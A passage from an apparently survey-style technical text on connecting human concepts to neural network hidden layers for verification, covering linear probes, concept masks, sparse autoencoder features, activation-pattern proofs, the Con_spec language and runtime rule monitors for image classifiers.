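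Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes to predict a network's output classes from the activations at each layer. In ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, the probe's error on new images fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last, with almost no increases along the way. They also probed a handwritten-digit network before training it, and its random weights alone cut the error from 8 percent to 2 percent. An accurate probe therefore shows that a linear formula can extract the concept from the activations, but not that training put the concept there or that later layers use it.

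It is also easy to train a meaningless probe. In a layer with n neurons, a flat boundary can almost always separate up to n + 1 points, whatever their labels. Some of Kim and colleagues' concepts had only 30 example images, and layers often have thousands of neurons, so perfect separation of the training images is no evidence that the probe has found a meaningful concept. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a vector. They typically trained each concept's vector 500 times against different random images, and kept the concept only if its measured influence on the predicted class was consistent.

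That test doesn't guarantee that the vector matches its name, because the vector reflects whatever the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. If most of the octagons in a training set are red, the "octagonal" probe may partly detect red. Only test images that separate shape from color, such as blue octagons and red circles, would reveal this.

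More recent work connects probes directly to logical rules. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attaching them to a frozen network as extra outputs, so that the stop-sign rule mentions nothing except outputs. The concepts can then be ones that nobody thought of when the network was trained, though each still needs labelled images. (Mapping the activations into a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, lets people specify a concept in words instead.)

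### Concept masks

A probe of this kind reports whether an octagon is somewhere in the image. A rule about a pedestrian's arm may need to know where the arm is, and for that purpose Fong and Vedaldi trained concept maps that return a mask, with one value for each position p:

M(p) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(p) > Tₖ] ).

Here Aₖ(p) is the activation of filter k at position p, Tₖ is the same high threshold that Bau and colleagues used, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights wₖ so that the mask matches areas people have marked. A position belongs to the concept if M(p) is above one half.

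In AlexNet's last filter layer, the weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 percent of the concepts. Most of the exceptions had few training images or filled less than 1 percent of the picture. Performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. A single filter can also help represent several concepts. For example, one filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and is useful for recognising all three.

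The bracket jumps from 0 to 1, which makes this formula awkward for a verifier. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used a smoother successor that applies one linear probe, with the same weights, at every position. They trained it on five body parts in two networks that detect people, choosing a layer for each part and tuning the threshold on separate images. In the better network, Mask R-CNN, the IoU was 0.44 for eyes, 0.33 for arms and legs, 0.21 for ankles and 0.18 for wrists. An IoU of 0.33 means that two areas of equal size share half their area. Schwalbe and colleagues had to derive the reference areas from marked joints and facial points, and if those areas are rough, the scores somewhat understate how accurate the masks are. Even so, a proof about "wrists" based on such a mask would apply to a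 region that only loosely follows wrists.

The threshold also affects the score for wrists, which drops from 0.18 to 0.12 at the default of 0.5. The probabilities may be misleading too. With one common training objective, the largest gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was about 0.62, so a threshold of 90 percent would be a poor guide to the actual frequency. The largest gap was 0.15 with the objective that Schwalbe and colleagues chose.

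### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the probes above, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to think of the concepts first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and people work out afterwards what each feature means.

In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the encoder turns the activations h into feature values c, and the decoder turns c back into an approximation ĥ:

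c = ReLU(Mh + b), ĥ = Mᵀc.

Each row of the table M is one feature's direction, and there are more rows than the layer has neurons. The language model stays frozen. Training adjusts M and b on millions of its activations to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so training favours representing each input with few of them, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

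An autoencoder with three features can undo the overlap in the example of wheels, lettering and faces. Each feature takes its weighted sum of the two neurons and subtracts 0.8 before the ReLU. For a face, the sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so only the face feature is active, with a value of 0.2. The decoder has its own weights, as in many later designs. They are five times as large as the directions, so the decoder restores (0.6, 0.8) exactly. If wheels and lettering appear together, however, all three features become active, and the face feature has the highest value.

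Later sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two approaches. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Reconstruction remains imperfect in practice, so replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ changes the model's behaviour.

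Modern autoencoders have between a hundred thousand and ten million features, too many for people to label by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that is now standard. A language model reads passages on which a feature activates and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of their autoencoders. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions tended to be lower where the actual activations were higher.

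### How accurate are the names?

Descriptions have improved since then, and many now score above 0.9, but a description with a high score can still be wrong in several ways. For example, the feature may fail to activate on inputs that fit its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) examined an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages don't explain these failures, because people who compared the failed passages with the originals called 79 percent indistinguishable, against 83 percent for genuine examples.

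About 6 percent of well-described features fail to activate on at least half of the text where they should. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four-fifths of their sample for activating too rarely or for not activating on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that sensitivity falls on average as autoencoders get larger. One known cause is absorption, in which a "maths" feature, for example, stays off when a more specific "algebra" feature activates, because using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. A rule that uses the "maths" feature to check whether text is about maths would then not apply to algebra.

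In the opposite error, a feature activates on more than its assigned meaning covers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that is active when a model works through a problem step by step. It turned out to respond to words such as "cube", "category" and "accurately", and it activated just as strongly on descriptions of artwork that used those words.

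A label can also be accurate without identifying a single feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is unavoidable because the features come from many layers, each with its own set. But the experts' notes show real differences between features with the same label, such as "algebra contexts" for one and "multiple languages" for another. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about seven candidate features. A specification therefore has to refer to a feature by its layer and number, and a proof about one "plural nouns" feature does not apply to the other 100.

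Even the scores may not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored similarly to those trained on trained models in several settings.

### What a verifier needs

To be used in a proof, a concept map needs a formula that a verifier can handle, a threshold, a known error rate, and a layer from which the concept can be read.

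| Concept map | Condition in the specification | Threshold | Evidence about errors | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | hᵢ ≥ t | A level that the neuron rarely exceeds | Overlap with areas people marked | The neuron's own |
| Linear probe | w·h + b ≥ t | Set with labelled inputs | Misses and false alarms on labelled inputs kept out of training | The one where the probe works best |
| Concept mask | The same, at each position | Tuned on separate images | Overlap with areas people marked | The best for each concept |
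| Sparse autoencoder feature | m·h + b > 0 | Zero, after training has set b | None until someone tests the name | The one the autoencoder was trained on |

The table's condition for an autoencoder feature assumes a ReLU encoder and is a half-space, like the condition for a probe. With a TopK encoder the condition is more complicated, because a feature stays on only if its value is among the k largest, so the verifier has to compare it with the values of all the other features.

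If someone already knows which concept a rule needs, a probe is usually the better choice, because the labelled examples used to train it also make it possible to measure its errors directly. An autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Its features can then suggest which probes to train.

Researchers choose which layer to read a concept from partly by trial and error. Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the last. Schwalbe and colleagues read ankles, eyes and legs best from the third layer they tried in Mask R-CNN, but arms and wrists from the fourth. Checking a rule about red octagons may therefore require reading colour from one layer and shape from another.

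None of these error rates is a guarantee. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) notes that a translation into human terms may be correct for one set of samples and still fail on others, and that checking every input is infeasible. Even with only 100 black or white pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible images. A verifier's search may find unusual images on which a probe with a low test error is wrong, as it may with a reference network.

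### Are concepts directions?

Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer, so that moving along it makes the concept more strongly present. This makes proof easier because the concept can be written as a half-space, which is a single linear inequality that verifiers accept directly. "Not octagonal" is another half-space, and "red and octagonal", read from one layer, is two inequalities. Bounds are also easy to compute. If h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, then the octagon probe h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 throughout that box, with no splitting into cases. A probe with its own hidden layer might fit the examples better, but it would add neurons to split on, as a reference network does.

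The evidence for this assumption is mixed. In its favour, linear probes often work well on new data, and changing activations along a feature's direction can have the expected effect. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next piece of text. Fong and Vedaldi found that their concept vectors allow a kind of arithmetic, in which "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" is closest to "sky". The match is weak, though, with a similarity of 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

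Fong and Vedaldi themselves called the linear form a limitation, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list newer methods that represent a concept as a subspace of several dimensions or as a curved surface. One direction may not be enough to represent the days of the week, for example. Because the days repeat in a cycle, a network might place them on a circle, and then no direction would correspond to "later in the week", since Sunday is next to Monday. A linear probe could still pick out Monday, because a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the rest. It could not pick out "Monday or Thursday" without also including the days between them on one side of the circle or the other.

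*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes the weak claim that some features are linear, meaning that they are represented as directions, from the universal claim that all are. Verification needs only the weak claim, for the concepts the specification mentions and in the layers it uses. People can test this for each concept with labelled inputs that were not used to train the probe.

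## How does a proof use an interpreted hidden layer?

A verifier can treat a hidden layer much as it treats an input. Someone specifies a region of hidden activations, and the verifier checks what the later layers do with every activation in that region. The methods differ in how meaningful their description of the region is to people. An activation pattern only lists which neurons are on or off. Other methods use a learned concept, such as "the road bends right", or comparisons between concepts, such as "more wheels than ears". All of these can produce proofs. Two related methods write concepts into logical rules but only test the rules on particular images.

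### Activation patterns

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of local stability. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one test image of a 1 differs from its closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Yet changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 is enough to make the network read it as an 8, so no stability proof around the training image can reach the test image. In every digit class, even the two most similar images differ by more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Stability proofs with that radius around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images.

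Two images of the same digit may still switch many of the same neurons on and off. An activation pattern for a class consists of a list of neurons that must be on and a list of neurons that must be off, and all other neurons may be in either state. Geng and colleagues build the lists by counting:

1. Run all the training images of the class through the network.
2. For each neuron, work out the share of these images on which it is on.
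3. Put the neuron on the "on" list if the share is at least δ, and on the "off" list if the share is at most 1 − δ.

They call δ the relaxing factor. At δ = 1, the lists contain only neurons that are in the same state for every training image of the class. Lowering δ to 0.99 relaxes this entry requirement, so more neurons get onto the lists, and fewer images match them all. The counts for test images show the trade-off:

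| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | Ones that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 |

In the small network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₂ − h₁, a pattern can cover more than a ball. At (1, 1) the first neuron is off and the second is on. Wherever that is the case, y = x₁ + x₂, which is positive because the second neuron is on. This proves y is positive wherever x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ > 0, including at points as distant as (−50, 100), whereas no box around (1, 1) with a radius of 1 or more is stable. However, the pattern leaves out the nearby point (1, 0.9), where y is also positive, because the first neuron is on there.

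Patterns also make verification faster, because they fix the states of many neurons that the verifier would otherwise have to split on.

Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check three properties:

- **Non-ambiguity:** no input follows the patterns of two different classes.
- **Robustness of the pattern:** the network gives every input that follows the pattern for a class that class.
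- **Robustness within a ball:** the same, but only for inputs that also lie within ε of a given image.

Non-ambiguity failed at δ = 1, where it was possible to construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits. At δ = 0.99, it held for every pair. Some of these pairs needed no verifier, because one pattern required a neuron to be on and the other required the same neuron to be off.

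In the main result, Marabou proved that at δ = 0.99 the network classifies as a 1 every possible image that follows the pattern, however far the image is from the training data. The proof covers 84 percent of the test images of ones, since 959 of the 1,135 follow the pattern. This figure applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it for MNIST. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of test images follow the pattern at δ = 0.99.

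Patterns also allow proofs over larger balls. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which the competition's specification was known to be false. When they added the patterns for δ = 0.99, they could prove stability at a radius of 0.3 for six of the seven. They also report a tenfold increase in radius, from 0.012 to 0.12, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but only for three of seven images and with δ lowered to 0.9, and the check ruled out only one wrong class per image. On MNIST, only 111 of 980 zeros follow the pattern at δ = 0.9, so the CIFAR-10 patterns may also cover few images.

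Many neurons on these lists turn out to be unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shortens a pattern by freeing one neuron at a time and keeping it free if the proof still works in Marabou. In a head-on encounter handled by ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, balls around three reference points covered 4 percent of the region in which the network advises "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26 percent, and the shortened pattern covered 32 percent. The method needs many calls to a verifier, so it does not scale to large networks. For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, the paper could only estimate which neurons a minimal pattern would need and could not verify the result.

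### What does a pattern without a human meaning certify?

The proof doesn't require anyone to know what the neurons in a pattern respond to, so it is easy to obtain but harder to use. It establishes very little about a single new image, because checking whether the image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already gives the class. The proof adds only that every other image with the same pattern gets the same class.

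Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 can serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit. For that, the images that follow the pattern must actually be ones, which a verifier cannot check. The evidence comes from labelled images, as it does for a probe. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits follow the pattern at δ = 0.99, which is encouraging. But the test images all show digits, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the regions they verify can also contain "garbage" images.

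A pattern can also cover inputs that the network misclassifies. At δ = 0.99, one image labeled as another digit follows the pattern for 0. If a verifier proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 0, the proof would guarantee that the network gets this image wrong, unless the label itself is wrong, as some MNIST labels are.

A pattern doesn't need an interpretation when it is only a step in a longer proof. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an input condition A guarantees an output condition B, as in the ACAS Xu benchmark. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes how to split this into two easier proofs with a pattern σ at a middle layer: A guarantees σ, and σ guarantees B. The conclusion mentions only inputs and outputs, whose meaning is known.

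The tool Prophecy finds such patterns with a decision tree. It records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains the tree to predict the network's output from them. If all the examples at a leaf have the same output, the path to that leaf becomes a rule. Rules can use thresholds as well as on-or-off states. Prophecy then passes the rule with the most supporting examples to Marabou.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network. One rule covered 78 percent of the test images of fives, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule was easy to prove because it uses the last layer, which has ten neurons. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202 and eight of the others to be below 1,779. If each neuron gives the score for one digit, as is usual, these conditions alone rule out every wrong answer except 9. A rule for the digit 2 uses an earlier layer with 32 neurons and was much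 harder to prove. It covered 18 percent of the test images of twos. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

These proofs also have a narrower scope than the rules. Prophecy searches for counterexamples only within the ranges of pixel values and activations found in the supporting training images. If the proof fails there, the tool narrows the activations to those of a single training image and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels to those of that image, which guarantees that the proof succeeds. A report that Prophecy has proved a rule therefore means little unless it also gives the ranges the proof covers.

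The tool can extract rules from much larger models, but those rules are only tested, not proved. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when CLIP would classify a car or truck correctly. The rule for correct answers was right on 67 percent of the test images it applied to. The rule for errors was right on 36 percent of those it applied to and caught only 8 percent of the errors.

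### A learned concept near the output

To prove a rule about what an image shows, someone has to connect the hidden region with a human concept. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for a driving network developed by Audi, which reads camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

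The output condition is a set of linear inequalities, but "the road bends right", like "octagonal", can't be written as a formula over pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a small network, which they call an input property characteriser, to detect whether the road bends right from the activations of a layer close to the output. It must classify every training image correctly. The verifier then searches for a list of activations at that layer for which the characteriser outputs yes and the remaining layers produce a dangerous output.

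The verifier doesn't have to analyze the earlier layers, which contain most of the neurons. This is sound because every image produces some list of activations at the chosen layer, so if no list leads to danger, no image does. But if the verifier may choose any activations, it will usually find a dangerous list that no image produces.

One remedy is to compute bounds on the activations any grid of pixels could produce. Cheng and colleagues found these bounds too broad as well, because the counterexamples were images without texture that experts rejected as unrealistic. They instead record the range of each neuron's activations on the training images and search only within those ranges. If a neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, the verifier searches only that interval.

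The proof now assumes that every image the car processes in operation produces activations within the recorded ranges. No one can prove this from the training data, so Cheng and colleagues add a monitor that runs in the car and raises a warning whenever an activation leaves its range, because the proof no longer applies at that moment.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose. Suppose that in training two neighbouring neurons each range from 0 to 1 but always stay within 0.1 of each other. The ranges alone still allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore also record the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. These bounds exclude such combinations and still take little computation to monitor.

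Under these conditions, they proved that the network does not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. The training images all came from one stretch of a German motorway, in varying weather and lanes, so other roads would need newly recorded ranges.

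Some concepts could not be used at all. A characteriser for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network discarding information in layers closer to the output, as it may not need information about adjacent lanes to choose a waypoint. Using a layer near the output therefore makes the proof easier but limits which concepts the rule can include. An earlier layer might still contain the missing concept, but using it would leave more layers to verify.

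The proof also assumes that the characteriser is right about every image, not just the training images. If it makes mistakes, Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. For example, if a fifth of all images show right bends and the characteriser misses one in twenty of them, γ is 1 percent. The guarantee then covers 99 percent of all images, even though the proof does not cover 5 percent of right bends.

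### Con_spec: a language for comparing concepts

A characteriser handles one concept at a time and needs labelled images for each. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a specification language, Con_spec, for rules about many concepts. It has two basic statements, which users can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

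- predict(x, c): the network assigns image x to class c.
- con₁ > con₂: concept con₁ is more strongly present in image x than concept con₂.

The second statement is the strength predicate. Because it compares two concepts, nobody has to choose a threshold for how much "wheels" counts as having wheels. A typical rule is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", it finds wheels more strongly present than ears. Mangal and colleagues see this as a check that the network answers "truck" for the right reasons. The language can also express that an image has a concept, by requiring it to be stronger than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list contains only concepts that are irrelevant to the image.

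The language leaves the meaning of concepts such as "wheels" to a concept map, rep, which takes a concept and an image and returns a number for the concept's strength in that image. The statement wheels > ears is true of an image x if rep(wheels)(x) > rep(ears)(x). Whether a rule is true of a network f therefore always depends on the concept map rep and the input scope B, the set of images for which the rule must hold. The same network can satisfy a rule under one concept map and violate it under another.

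Mangal and colleagues divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which computes the class from the embedding. Their concept maps, which compute the strength of each concept, also take only the embedding as input. They prove that the network satisfies a rule on a set of images B if and only if the head satisfies it on the embeddings of those images. This holds because the class and the concept strengths depend on the image only through its embedding, so two images with the same embedding satisfy the same statements. The verifier can therefore ignore the encoder, which is usually much larger than the head.

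The theorem doesn't provide the set of embeddings, and computing it exactly would mean analysing the encoder after all. Mangal and colleagues replace the set with a box around the embeddings of known images, as Cheng and colleagues do. The box may contain embeddings that no image produces and may leave out the embeddings of new images.

CLIP makes it possible to define a concept without labelled images. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The concept "metallic" is represented by the average embedding of dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's embedding.

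This works for CLIP's own embeddings, but the network under test has different ones. Mangal and colleagues therefore train an affine map, z = Mw + d, where w is the network's embedding of an image and z approximates CLIP's embedding of the same image. M is a table of weights and d is a list of constants, and training minimises the average squared error. The verifier then doesn't have to analyse CLIP's image encoder, as long as the map loses no relevant information.

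**The linear constraints.** Cosines are not linear, which would normally be a problem for a solver. But if q₁ and q₂ are the directions of the two concepts, the statement con₁ > con₂ means

z·q₁ / (‖z‖‖q₁‖) > z·q₂ / (‖z‖‖q₂‖).

The length ‖z‖ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

z·(q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) > 0.

Since z is an affine function of w, each strength predicate is a single linear inequality in the network's own embedding and defines a half-space, as a probe does. To check the rule about trucks, the solver searches the box for an embedding where "truck" has the highest score but ears are at least as strong as wheels. If the head is a single linear layer, all of these conditions are linear.

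Suppose an embedding has two numbers, w₁ for the strength of wheels and w₂ for the strength of ears, and the head outputs "truck" if w₁ > 0.5w₂. The rule to verify is that the head outputs "truck" only when wheels are stronger than ears. In the box where both numbers run from 0 to 1, the embedding (0.6, 1) is a counterexample, because the head outputs "truck" although ears are stronger. The rule holds throughout the smaller box where w₁ runs from 0.7 to 1 and w₂ from 0 to 0.6, because wheels are always stronger there. When a rule fails, the solver can also find how badly it fails by maximising the amount by which ears exceed wheels among embeddings labelled "truck", which is 0.5 in the larger box.

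### The ResNet18 study

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, with a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People had marked each photograph for 18 concepts, such as having wheels, having wings or being hairy. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images had it. Trucks have 6 relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons that ought to hold for a truck. There are 522 such comparisons across all ten classes.

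The network labelled 96.7 percent of test images correctly, and its head was a single linear layer. On test images, the affine map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786). Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often the comparisons held on test images. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving the concept "text". These results support the concept map, but they come from a statistical test of the map and the network together.

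For the proofs, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of training images. They tried three kinds of box, and report results for trucks and cars:

| Box around the embeddings of | Result |
|---|---|
| All images that the network assigns to the class | The largest violations |
| Only the correctly classified ones | Smaller violations for every rule |
| Groups that share an activation pattern, found with the method behind Prophecy (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller still overall, with different rules failing in different boxes |

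Among the truck rules, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large one. Three of the small boxes had no violations, but each contained only one embedding. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local stability. They also ran the same kind of check on CLIP itself, using boxes around the average embedding of a class. The solver found a counterexample for every rule, even in the smallest boxes.

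Most of these violations are probably weak evidence about how the network handles real photographs. A box in 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners, and the solver may combine the highest value of one number with the lowest of another even if no image produces that combination. Mangal and colleagues often traced violations to such combinations, and they call a formal definition of realistic inputs an important open challenge. Checking each rule took at most a few seconds.

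Mangal and colleagues also present an example as evidence that the map does not faithfully align the network's embedding space with CLIP's for all inputs. The network misclassified a photograph of a plane as a ship, whereas CLIP recognised the plane. When they mapped the network's embedding of the photograph into CLIP's space and classified it there, the result was also "ship".

Another explanation for the same observation is that the map was right and the network's encoder had already represented the plane as something like a ship. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) rely on this reading in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. For images that CLIP classifies correctly, they compare the class of the mapped embedding with CLIP's own answer. They attribute the network's error to the encoder if the two differ and to the head if they match. By this measure,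 the encoder was responsible for about 90 percent of the errors caused by deliberate small pixel changes and about 40 percent of ordinary errors. But the method assumes a high-quality map, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish a bad map from a bad encoder.

Hu and colleagues also use the concept comparisons to detect errors while the network runs. They check which comparisons hold for a new image and whether that pattern is more typical of correctly or incorrectly classified images. This method was right about 80 percent of the time. Unlike the solver's results, it provides no guarantee for any region.

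A proof about a hidden region covers a new image only if the image's activations fall inside the region, so someone has to check this when the image arrives. The methods differ in which region that is and in what else people have to accept:

| Method | Activations covered | What a proof establishes | What people have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern (Geng and colleagues) | All that match the "on" and "off" lists | They all lead to the same class | Nothing about meaning, unless they treat the pattern as a definition of the class |
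| Decision-tree rule (Gopinath and colleagues) | Those that satisfy the rule, within the ranges of the supporting images | They all lead to the same class | The same |
| Characteriser (Cheng and colleagues) | Those within the training ranges for which the characteriser answers yes | The output is never dangerous | The characteriser recognises right bends |
| Con_spec (Mangal and colleagues) | A box around known embeddings | Whenever the class is "truck", wheels are stronger than ears | CLIP, the captions and the affine map measure the concepts correctly |

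### Checking rules while the network runs

Proofs become difficult when a rule relates several concepts at different places in an image, so Schwalbe and colleagues evaluated such rules on one image at a time instead of proving them for a whole region. Their main rule is that if a pixel belongs to a head or limb, the network should have detected a person there. The body parts are located by concept masks attached to the network's hidden layers, and the people by its ordinary output. A violation suggests that the hidden layers represent a body part, such as an arm, but the output misses the person.

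Masks and detections are numbers between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to such numbers. In one version, "a and b" is the product ab, "not a" is 1 − a, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab. The alarm for a pixel is 1 minus the rule's truth value, or a(1 − b). If the mask gives a pixel 0.8 for "arm" and the detector gives it 0.1 for "person", the alarm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ordinary logic would require rounding both numbers to yes or no, which would lose the difference between a clear violation and a borderline one.

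Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor on two person detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed a large enough patch of a person. Given one faulty and one sound image, the monitor gave the faulty one the higher alarm about 70 percent of the time for EfficientDet and 63 percent for Mask R-CNN; guessing would give 50 percent. With a high alarm threshold, about 95 percent of the alarms for EfficientDet were correct, but the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. It was better at locating errors within images. Given one faulty and one sound pixel, it gave the faulty one the higher alarm about 85 percent of the time for EfficientDet and 83 percent for Mask R-CNN.

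Fuzzy logic improved these rankings only slightly over ordinary logic, but it had a larger advantage at the default alarm threshold. On EfficientDet, it raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of errors caught, from 0.42 to as much as 0.59.

The images with the strongest alarms also revealed specific weaknesses. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object in front divided the view of their body in two. Developers can use these findings to decide which training images to add. But the monitor can't detect a person when the network has registered neither the person nor any body part, because the rule then holds automatically. This work is testing in the sense used here, although Schwalbe and colleagues call it verification, and they acknowledge that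 it depends on how representative the test data are.

### Searching for images that break a rule

A test can be more demanding if it searches for violations instead of relying on the test images to contain them. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose to search for a small pixel change to a given image that makes a rule false. For the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign, the search has to find an image that the network still registers as red and octagonal but no longer classifies as a stop sign. An ordinary attack on the classifier only has to produce the wrong class, and it might do so by making the network stop registering the image as red, which would not violate the rule.

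Fuzzy logic makes the search practical. If "and" is treated as multiplication, the rule's truth value is 1 − ro(1 − s), where r, o and s are the network's values for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign". This function is smooth, so existing attack methods can follow its gradient, changing the pixels step by step to push the truth value towards zero. The probes for "red" and "octagonal" may use different layers, which Con_spec's single embedding does not allow.

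Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs counting as a successful attack on such a rule are a subset of those counting as a successful attack on the class alone, because a violation needs the right concepts as well as the wrong class. They describe this as a smaller search space, but fewer targets do not necessarily make a search faster. The extra requirement may make violations harder to find.

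Rules in the other direction can reveal faults that an ordinary attack misses. One such rule is that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign. A search may find an image that the network still confidently classifies as a stop sign, although the probe for "octagonal" no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would not report this image because its class has not changed. The fault may lie in the classifier or in the probe.

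The 2025 proposal contained no experiments. In October 2026, Dankworth and Schwalbe, with two colleagues, reported results for several image models and a code-processing task. They retrained networks on the violations they had found. The retrained networks resisted attacks about as well as networks retrained on ordinary attacks, and the new method was better at removing semantic biases, meaning reliance on the wrong features. As the 2025 paper had anticipated, retraining changes the hidden layers, so the probes that defined the rule may stop working and need retraining too.

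A violation found this way is a counterexample to the rule as the probes define it, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Finding no violation does not prove that the rule holds, because gradient methods try only some of the possible changes.

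## What does a proof show if the interpretation is wrong?

Suppose a verifier proves that whenever a probe for octagons is positive, the network outputs "stop sign". The theorem links that output to an inequality in the hidden activations, which defines a positive probe result. It stays true even if the probe actually responds to the colour red, but it would then be wrong to describe it as a theorem about octagons. The same is true of rules in Con_spec, the language of Mangal and colleagues. Ideally the concept map agrees with what the image shows, but the definition accepts any function from images to numbers, so a bad map doesn't make a proof invalid.

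Counterexamples can mislead in the same way. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that a changed image may break the stop-sign rule only because the network still registers "red" after the change has turned the sign grey.

### Two probes that agree on all the data

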